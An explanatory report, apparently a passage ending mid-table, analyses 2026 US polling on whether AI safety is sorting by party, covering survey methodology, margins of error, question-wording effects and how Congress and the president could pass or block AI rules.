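# Is AI safety becoming a party issue in the United States, and how would that change AI scenarios?

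## What would make AI safety a party issue?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. It became a subject of American electoral politics in 2026, and voters in both parties told pollsters they wanted the government to act. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, found that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters a few days later found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the results.

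The Republican-led Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI, and President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). In *Washington's AI paralysis* (September 2026), Basu called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" and probably until early 2029, whichever party won the midterms. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. They plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

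Politicians may have divided by party while voters have not. But voters could agree less than these figures suggest, and one president can veto a measure that most people in both parties would accept.

### Sorting and polarization

Partisan sorting happens when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Polarization happens when views move toward opposite extremes. A country can polarize without sorting if moderates in both parties move in equal numbers to the two ends of the scale, because party still doesn't predict people's views. Sorting can also happen without polarization, if worried people collect in one party but nobody's opinion gets any stronger. Pollsters often use one word for both. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue", which seems to mean that the two parties' supporters give similar answers.

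The usual measure of sorting is the party gap: the difference, in percentage points, between Republicans and Democrats giving the same answer. Take a country with two parties of equal size in which 60% of all people worry about AI. That national figure fits very different countries, two of which look like this:

| | 60/60 country | 90/30 country |
|---|---|---|
| Worried in party A | 60% | 90% |
| Worried in party B | 60% | 30% |
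| Worried overall | 60% | 60% |
| Party gap | 0 points | 60 points |
| Correlation of worry with party | 0 | about 0.61 |

For a yes-or-no question and two equal parties, the correlation is half the gap between the parties, written as a fraction, divided by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the overall share who answer yes. In the 90/30 country, the correlation is 0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.61. Someone there who knew only a stranger's party could correctly guess whether the stranger was worried 80% of the time. In the 60/60 country, knowing the party doesn't help, and the best strategy is to guess that everyone is worried, which is right 60% of the time.

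Answers to real survey questions fall somewhere between no correlation with party and a perfect one. Approval of a sitting president divides the parties about as sharply as any question does. Ipsos (2026), polling for Reuters in August, found that 82% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of Trump's performance. If the parties were equal in size, that would be a correlation of about 0.78. In AP-NORC's September survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a correlation of about 0.23 on the same assumption.

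An issue is cross-cutting to the degree that each party has people on both sides of it. The 60/60 country is the pure case, but even in the 90/30 country almost a third of party B is worried, so a politician could still find allies in that party.

### How much of a gap is noise

Pollsters print a margin of error for the whole sample. The margin for a gap between the parties is much larger, because each party is only part of the sample and both percentages carry error. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 people from each party and 60% of each say they are worried. The standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 3.1 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 6 points. If 90% of one party and 30% of the other were worried, the margin would be just under 5 points. So with 500 respondents per party, a gap of less than 5 or 6 points may be only sampling error.

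In practice the margin is often wider, because pollsters weight their respondents to match the population, which makes the results somewhat less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a "design effect" of 1.67 for its summer survey, which would widen the 6 points to nearly 8. Ipsos reported a margin of 2.9 points for its August poll as a whole, but with 324 Republicans and 357 Democrats, the margins were 5.6 and 5.3 points for the parties and about 7.7 for the gap between them. Larger samples reduce the margin. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 people for a June poll, enough to measure a gap to within about 4 points.

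YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, unlike the 22-point gap AP-NORC found in September. It is harder to say whether the gap grew over the summer, because the two pollsters used different panels and wording, the AI laboratories issued public warnings between the polls, and comparing the gaps combines the errors of both. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap on whether government has done too little to regulate AI went from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer, a change too small to show a trend.

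### Four things that can sort separately

People can agree about a danger but disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. Party divisions can therefore develop at different speeds in at least four areas: how worried people are, which policies they want, whom they trust, and what politicians do.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in September. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows the same pattern of shared concern and disagreement over policy, since the rest of its headline notes that views on regulation differ.

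Voters can divide by party over whom they trust on AI even when they agree on priorities. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether safety or innovation should come first. Safety was the choice of 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, a gap within the noise for a sample that size. In the same poll, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Either question alone would give a misleading picture of how partisan AI is.

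Issue ownership, voters' belief that one party handles an issue better or cares about it more, is also a matter of trust, and pollsters disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. An undated Navigator Research survey put the parties at 23% and 25%, respectively. Yet Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same week that AP-NORC began its interviews, gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among voters. The answer options may explain part of the difference, since respondents who cannot choose "neither" have to pick a side. Using the AP-NORC data, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party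 is better on AI.

Politicians can also divide before their voters do, and voters may then follow. Political scientists think one of the main ways sorting happens is through elite cues, which are signals to supporters from a party's leaders or media about which position the party holds.

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or legislate, is separate from all of these. A voter can favour strict AI rules without thinking about them in the polling booth. When Ipsos asked in August for the most important problem facing the country, its published table of answers had no category for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a November NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two subjects, so a person angry about a nearby data center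 would have said yes.

### What "AI" means in a poll question

Most of the polling has that problem. Worries about jobs, children's safety online, electricity prices and chatbot bias are real political issues, but they are separate from AI safety, and each has its own party politics. For instance, complaints that chatbots lean left tend to come from Republicans, and complaints that they discriminate tend to come from Democrats.

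In Annenberg's summer survey, the gap between the parties varied by issue. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm to jobs (66% to 50%) and to children's safety online (66% to 57%), and more likely to oppose new data centers nearby (69% to 54%). The gap was widest, at 22 points, on whether government has done too little to regulate AI. But Annenberg did not ask about losing control of AI, and respondents who want more regulation may be thinking of jobs, children's safety or data centers. These attitudes also do not move together. Opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points between spring and summer, while the share saying that government had done too little rose by 2 or 3, within the margin of error.

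Reuters/Ipsos did ask about control in its October poll, and fewer voters were concerned about that than about work. 62% worried that AI could slip out of control and endanger humanity, while 84% called it a threat to American workers.

News reports have the same problem. Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage about common ground between the parties on AI. The passage lists threats to jobs, energy prices, education, privacy and mental health, but not loss of control. When Congress looked for something to pass before the midterms, the only plausible candidate was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A bipartisan vote on that measure would have revealed very little about where the parties stand on AI safety.

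### How AI rules pass or fail

A federal law needs a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Senators can also filibuster most bills by keeping debate open indefinitely, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. The main way around this is budget reconciliation, which lets a bill on taxes, spending and debt pass the Senate by simple majority. Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of these bills.

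Those rules explain why the best-known AI provision so far was tied to federal funding. In 2025 Republicans wanted a reconciliation bill to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in federal funds (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

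Politicians use "moratorium" for two different policies. The 2025 proposal was a state-law moratorium, a temporary ban on states enforcing AI laws. It was a form of preemption, which means a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws, and it would not have slowed AI development. The other policy is a development pause, which would halt or slow the building of more powerful AI systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, was talking about a development pause when he rejected calls for an emergency moratorium in September 2026.

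Two-thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 or more in the Senate. If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, they would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Democrats could also put AI provisions into a bill that Congress must pass every year, as Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested to Reuters. The president could still veto such a bill, but that would be politically harder.

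Executive orders, which are the president's instructions to federal agencies, need no votes. They can change what those agencies buy, fund and enforce, but they cannot by themselves repeal a state's law. The next president can also revoke them, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

Deadlock is therefore poor evidence that the parties have taken opposing sides on AI safety. A determined president can block AI legislation even when his own party in Congress is divided over it. Members' votes and the bills they sponsor are much better evidence than which bills become law.

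### Three rival answers

One answer is that AI safety is already sorted by party, at least among political leaders. Basu describes Trump as "all gas, no brakes" on AI and congressional Democrats as gathering around a sense of urgency. On this view, voters in the two parties still overlap, but they will move apart as they take cues from their leaders. If so, party should predict how members of Congress vote on AI safety, and the gaps among voters should widen. AI scenario writers would call this a polarized world, though "sorted" is more precise, as opposed to a bipartisan world, where a politician's party does not predict their position on AI safety.

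Others hold that the issue is **cross-cutting**. Eichen and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, expected a partisan divide on AI because the parties differ so much over regulating business. In their April 2025 poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, and party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, age, education and other traits. But ideology and party overlap so heavily that controlling for one can hide the effect of the other, so the raw 12-point gap is more relevant to whether voters are sorting by party. A November 2025 poll of likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, *National AI Toplines* (2025), also suggests that the issue is cross-cutting. Most Democrats and most Republicans gave opposite answers when asked which of two outcomes worried them more when government regulates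 business, but 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer about regulating AI. If the issue is cross-cutting, we would expect Democrats and Republicans to sponsor the same bills and vote for them together, as Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have tried to do with a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

The remaining answer is that AI safety is **split inside each party**. Polls would show a modest party gap, as they would if the issue cut across parties, but here the main fight is over what each party's own position should be. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence, while other Democrats ask for a select committee or federal safety reviews. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that a leading House Democrat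 had undercut a bipartisan draft. Among Republicans, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks tells worried laboratories to slow themselves down, while Senator Josh Hawley investigates AI as an existential risk. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development". A third of Republican voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that Trump's administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. A small party gap could easily widen, because a faction that won control of one party could turn AI safety into a party issue fairly quickly.

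## Are Republican and Democratic voters equally worried about AI?

On the longest-running measure of worry about AI, Republicans were more worried than Democrats until 2025, when the two parties were equally worried. Polls in 2026 that asked other questions, such as whether people like AI or trust the companies that make it, found Democrats clearly more negative. Question wording explains part of the difference between these results, and the change of president may explain another part.

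### From a Republican lead to a tie

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". They can answer more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew changed the wording after the first survey, in November 2021, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks people usually do, such as recognizing speech (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 figures are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

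In that first survey, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The share among Republicans was about 15 points higher, and the gap was nearly as wide in 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). By then the shares had risen to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025, when Pew interviewed 5,023 adults, they were 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.) Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, reported that 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited, which left only about one in ten who were mostly excited.

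The national figure barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, because a 9-point fall among Republicans largely cancelled out a 5-point rise among Democrats.

Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, put concern at 52%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the result down by age but not by party, and the age figures can't show whether the parties are still tied. Over a year, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, which would fit a new Democratic lead. But the most concerned group, at 59%, was people aged 65 and over, who lean Republican.

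Pew also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so a Republican who became more excited about AI could move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited" without worrying any less. The question is about AI in daily life, so most people probably think of chatbots, work and privacy before they think of losing control of advanced systems.

### Support for AI development, day by day

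Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, measured something closer to approval. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 people a day since April 18, 2024. His scripts publish the answers and recruit respondents from about 90,000 eligible Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The main question is how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a seven-point scale that Jones scores from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 respondents.

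Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30, so people still mildly supported AI development on average. Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages, which show support rising by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then falling by 0.98 points a year. Republicans' average support has been higher than Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

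To test whether the two parties' trends really differed, Jones used a linear regression with an interaction between month and party. In its simplest form, that is:

support = a + b × month + c × party + d × (month × party)

If one party is coded 0 and the other 1, b is the monthly trend in the first party and b + d is the trend in the second. When d is zero, the two lines are parallel. Jones found a p-value below 0.001 for d, meaning that if the trends were the same, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand samples. He gives no estimate of d, so the test shows that the trends differed but not by how much.

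Support rose and then fell, so a single straight line for each party also describes it poorly and can't reliably date the crossover. The December 2024 date comes from the monthly averages, which are noisy. Jones's comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 330 respondents a month, and perhaps 130 from each party, the margin of error on one month's party gap would be around 0.4 points, so the crossover could easily have come a few months earlier or later. We can be more confident in the Republican lead itself, because it lasted a year and a half.

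An earlier version of the study, *Americans' Support for AI Development*, covered roughly the first year, when support was rising, and rising faster among Republicans. The gap therefore seems to have opened before the general decline began, because Republicans became more supportive of AI more quickly.

Prolific's users are not a random sample of the country. Fewer than 5% of Jones's respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. People who earn money from online tasks may well think about AI differently from retired voters.

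### Democrats like AI less and trust its makers less

Conventional polls in 2026 also found Republicans more positive about AI than Democrats. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters by telephone and text message between February 27 and March 3. Smith (2026) reported in *Poll* that 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively, compared with 20% and 56% of Democrats and 26% and 48% of independents.

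With 400 voters from each party, the margin of error on the 23-point gap in negative views would be about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the parties were equal in size, the correlation between party and holding a negative view would be about 0.23. Voters are much more divided by party over Trump himself, and a third of Republicans were neither positive nor negative.

Fox News (2026) found in April that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavorably. In both the NBC and Fox polls, independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, which fits Jones's finding that Republicans warmed to AI faster.

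The Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States, shows a similar change. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with gaps in percentage points. The party gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Among Republicans, 44% told the pollsters that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

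In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among Democrats, 65% had little or no confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. In 2024, the figures were 59% for Democrats and 60% for Republicans.

### Why the answers differ

Five of these results, with the share of each party giving the more negative answer:

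| Question | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| Negative view of AI | NBC News, February–March 2026 | 33% | 56% | 23 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
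| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

The dates could explain some of this. Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned in June 2025, and the parties may have moved apart since then. But Republicans in Jones's sample already supported AI development more than Democrats did in the summer of 2025. The two samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

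AP-NORC offers a better comparison because it asked the same people several questions at once. Democrats and Republicans differed over the speed of AI development, but similar shares of each said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About 8 in 10 of all adults said so, according to Ortutay and Sanders. That overall figure alone doesn't show that the party gap is small, since 100% of one party and 60% of the other would also average 80%.

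Of the items in the table's polls, human control comes closest to AI safety, and Republicans and Democrats give similar answers on it. But it is easy to endorse, because respondents can call it very important without giving up anything for it or even believing that losing control is likely.

Some voters also evidently worry about AI without disliking it. In the NBC poll, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 46% had negative feelings about it. If the voters in this group are disproportionately Republican, the parties could be closer in how they judge AI's risks than in how they feel about it, but Smith gives no party figures for the risk question.

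People who fear AI may still not want to slow its development if other countries would pull ahead, as the September Politico poll suggested. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans also put more weight than Democrats on competing with other countries and on economic growth, while Democrats put more weight on the environment. A Republican and a Democrat who are equally worried about AI could therefore disagree about whether it is developing too fast.

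That doesn't explain why YouGov found a gap of only 5 points on speed. A Fox News poll in January also found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say the use of AI was moving too fast. All three pollsters found a gap in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

### Does worry follow the White House?

Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power in Washington. If the same is true of worry, the president's supporters would become less worried about AI and his opponents more worried, whichever party he belongs to. Pew asked three relevant questions under both Joe Biden and Trump, which allows a rough test of this idea.

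Suppose the gap between the parties, measured as the share of Republicans giving a worried answer minus the share of Democrats, has two parts. One is a constant difference, L. The other is an amount, W, by which holding the White House makes a party less worried relative to the other party. The gap would then be L + W under Biden and L − W under Trump, so L is the average of the two gaps and W is half the difference between them.

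| Worried answer | Republicans minus Democrats, under Biden | Republicans minus Democrats, under Trump | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | +13 (2023) | −1 (2025) | +6 | 7 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | +16 (2024) | −13 (2026) | +1.5 | 14.5 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | +1 (2024) | −12 (2026) | −5.5 | 6.5 |

All three gaps moved as the hypothesis predicts. Confidence in the government moved the most. The share of Republicans with little or none fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. This is the least surprising result, since the question is about the government, which had just passed from Democratic to Republican control. The change also came quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they had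 little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Few of them can have been judging the new administration's record on AI.

An L of +6 for concern would mean that Republicans tend to worry about AI somewhat more than Democrats when the effect of the presidency is set aside. Some independent support comes from earlier research, cited by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, that linked political conservatism with distrust of AI and reluctance to adopt it. On this reading, the parties tied in 2025 because having a Republican president reassured Republicans, who would otherwise have worried more, and they would become the more worried party again under a Democrat. A party gap that reverses with each change of president would be much shallower than the lasting divide that might make AI safety one party's cause.

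But a model with two unknowns can always fit two readings, so the table can't show that the model is right. The best available check is the period from 2021 to 2023, when the presidency did not change hands. The gap in concern stayed at roughly 13 to 15 points even though worry rose steeply in both parties, as the hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis has limits, though, because most of the growth in Democratic worry came before Trump returned to office. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points while Biden was president, and by only 5 more after that. The earlier rise was probably due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

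Other things changed along with the presidency. Jones mentions the growing commercialization of AI, which might appeal to Republicans, and Elon Musk's growing association with it, which might put Democrats off. Anthropic's reputation also counts against the simplest version of the White House hypothesis, that a Republican president made Republicans feel better about AI in general. If that were right, Republicans should have come to rate Anthropic well above how Democrats rate it, as they did with OpenAI, but its party gap in 2026 was 1 point. Axios notes that the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters may be responding more to how the president treats each company than to who is president. Most people also know Anthropic less well than OpenAI, which may matter too.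 Only 6% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used its chatbot, Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT.

Democrats are also more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effects outside government, which suggests a general change of mood more than a narrow judgment of who runs the agencies. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what impact they expected AI to have over the next ten years. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact on the effectiveness of government (37% to 22%). They were 14 points more likely to expect one on films, music and other creative arts (50% to 36%), which depend much less on the president.

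Fewer people may have changed their minds than these polls suggest. Jones recruits new respondents every day, and Pew's published figures compare the people who identified with each party at the time of each poll. If people who like AI joined the Republicans during the 2024 campaign, Republican worry would have fallen without any individual becoming less worried.

Age is a weaker explanation, because the parties' age profiles differ too little for it to matter much. Axios points out that younger voters lean left and are anxious about entry-level jobs, and Pew's surveys show concern rising among the young and falling among people over 50 between 2023 and 2025. But if the share of people under 50 were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, these changes would account for only about 1 of the 14 points by which the party gap moved.

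The midterms may help to separate two versions of the hypothesis. Jones writes about a party's power in the federal government as a whole. If that is what matters, Democrats should become a little more comfortable with AI once the majorities they won in November take office in January 2027. If only the presidency matters, the new Congress should make no difference, and the next real test will come when a Democrat wins the White House.

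## Do the two parties' voters want the same AI rules?

Majorities of Republicans and Democrats want stricter AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but most voters in both parties doubt that the government can regulate AI well. Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether the United States should work with other countries on AI. Few voters treat AI as one of their main concerns, though the number grew quickly in 2026.

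### More rules, with safety first

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more. Independents were the least likely to want it, which would be surprising if support for regulation were a Democratic position that weakened toward the right. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

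Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether AI rules should put the public interest or innovation first. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 80% chose the public interest, including 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans. With about 400 voters from each party, the 6-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance. Answers differed much more by age, with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing the public interest. A Democratic and a Republican firm run the Fox poll together, so slanted wording is less likely than in most polls on AI. But "the public interest" is hard to oppose, and it covers scams and electricity bills as well as loss of control over AI.

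In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Respondents saw two invented regulatory proposals side by side and picked one. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature from the others.

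Across the seven countries, people picked proposals aimed at safety about 12 points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. If the researchers assigned the aims independently, half of the pairs had the same aim on both sides. In the other half, the safety proposal must have won about 62% of the time, which is a clear majority but smaller than Fox's 80%. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Left–right ideology made no measurable difference, but that result pools all seven countries and measures ideology rather than party.

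### The alternative changes the answer

The most detailed poll on AI safety itself is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Most of its questions paired two policies, gave the strongest objection to each, and asked people to pick one or say they were not sure. The policies included no regulation, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (in effect, a development pause), and mandatory standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against making bioweapons and against AI evading human control.

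Voters chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and standards over the ban by 66% to 21%. When the only options were the ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Support for a development pause was therefore either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative, and an advocate on either side could mislead readers by accurately quoting only one of those figures. The institute interprets the 63% as mostly a rejection of having no rules, which seems right given how much support for the ban fell when standards were the alternative.

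Data centers produced the same pattern. Support for banning them locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with guardrails, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. (The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have switched for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.)

The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Five questions were forced choices, such as required or voluntary review, and three asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for standards rather than no regulation. Wording can evidently move support by almost 20 points, though a majority favored oversight in every version.

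The parties were close on most of these questions. Among Democrats, 82% preferred standards to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans. Similarly, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The institute calls the party differences "negligible", which is a bit strong for a sample with about 340 Republicans. After weighting, the margin of error on these gaps is around 7 points, so a measured gap of 5 points is compatible with no gap or with one of 12.

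The institute's most striking figure, the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, is weaker evidence than the results of its forced-choice questions. It comes from an agree-or-disagree question, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads. The statement also didn't specify how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost. Another statement combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it, so people who believe only one of them had no good answer to give.

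### Two sponsors ask about state laws

In June 2025, while Congress was considering the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, TechNet, a network of technology executives, announced that 76% of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development (TechNet's *Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy*). A year later, the AI Policy Institute reported that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Each result suited its sponsor, since TechNet was campaigning for a national standard and the AI Policy Institute, according to its *New Polling*, educates people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence and has a sister organisation that builds support for a policy agenda.

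The questions differed in ways that favoured each side. TechNet's respondents chose between a national policy and separate state policies, and the answers add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as undecided. The question numbers in TechNet's (2025) summary suggest that this question came after others about whether a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big companies and whether states were competent to judge security risks. The AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, that states should regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and half of its respondents chose it. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 14% were unsure.

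Those two results look contradictory, but they aren't. Anyone who wants state rules only until Congress acts presumably wants national rules in the end. If we count those people on the national side, the two polls match each other, and they also match a question that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 about which level of government should take the lead:

| | National | State | Not sure | National, among those with a view |
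|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | 76% | 24% | not offered | 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 52% | 15% | 33% | 78% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 66% | 20% | 14% | 77% |

The results match partly by luck, since the three questions differed. Still, most people with a view seem to want national rules eventually and to object to blocking state laws before those rules exist. The AI Policy Institute instead counted the middle group with those who want permanent state authority, and so reported that 70% want states to keep some power. The sponsors' interests seem to have affected the questions and headlines more than they affected people's opinions. TechNet's format also hid how many people had no opinion, a group that made up a third of Annenberg's respondents.

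Republican leaders have pushed for preemption, but most Republican voters have not backed it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would bar states from regulating AI. Annenberg found that 15% of each party wanted the states to take the lead.

Other sponsors found more opposition by describing how preemption would happen or whom it would affect. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reported that voters in November 2025 opposed adding a preemption measure to "a military spending bill" by three to one. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, put opposition to the 2025 ban at 59%, rising to 70% when the question mentioned protecting children.

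Forced choices can also mislead when the two options leave out a view many people hold. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticized a March poll by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research for asking people to choose between helping workers at the expense of tech companies' profits and helping those companies profit while eliminating jobs. Someone who expects AI to benefit both workers and companies could not say so. ITIF also pointed out that the poll's last slide identified which messages increased support for Democrats.

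ITIF's other main complaint is less convincing. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 69% of people thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. ITIF dismissed the question as science fiction and preferred another result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. But people can be hopeful about AI in general and still fear superintelligence, and only the superintelligence question is about AI safety.

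### Where the parties part

Balara reported that voters were almost evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI (51%) or act independently (49%). About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act alone. This partisan gap of about 20 points was far larger than the gap on putting the public interest first in the same poll.

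In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in five of the other countries preferred international ones. The Fox result suggests that Americans are divided rather than indifferent, with opposing views that cancel out in the average. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, though. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. The question specified allies and didn't offer acting alone as the alternative, so Republicans may object less to cooperation than to the US losing the freedom to act alone. Even so, a party gap on international rules is awkward, because an AI agreement submitted to the Senate as a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

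The parties' voters also disagree about whether the federal government can regulate AI well. Republicans were more sceptical in 2024, but Democrats had overtaken them by February 2026, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows. Democrats are therefore more likely than Republicans to want regulation but less likely to think that the government can do it well. Republicans have become more confident, but most still doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, even though their own party is in power.

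Here are seven of the policy questions, with the share of each party giving the answer described:

| Answer | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the public interest before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 77% | 83% | 6 points |
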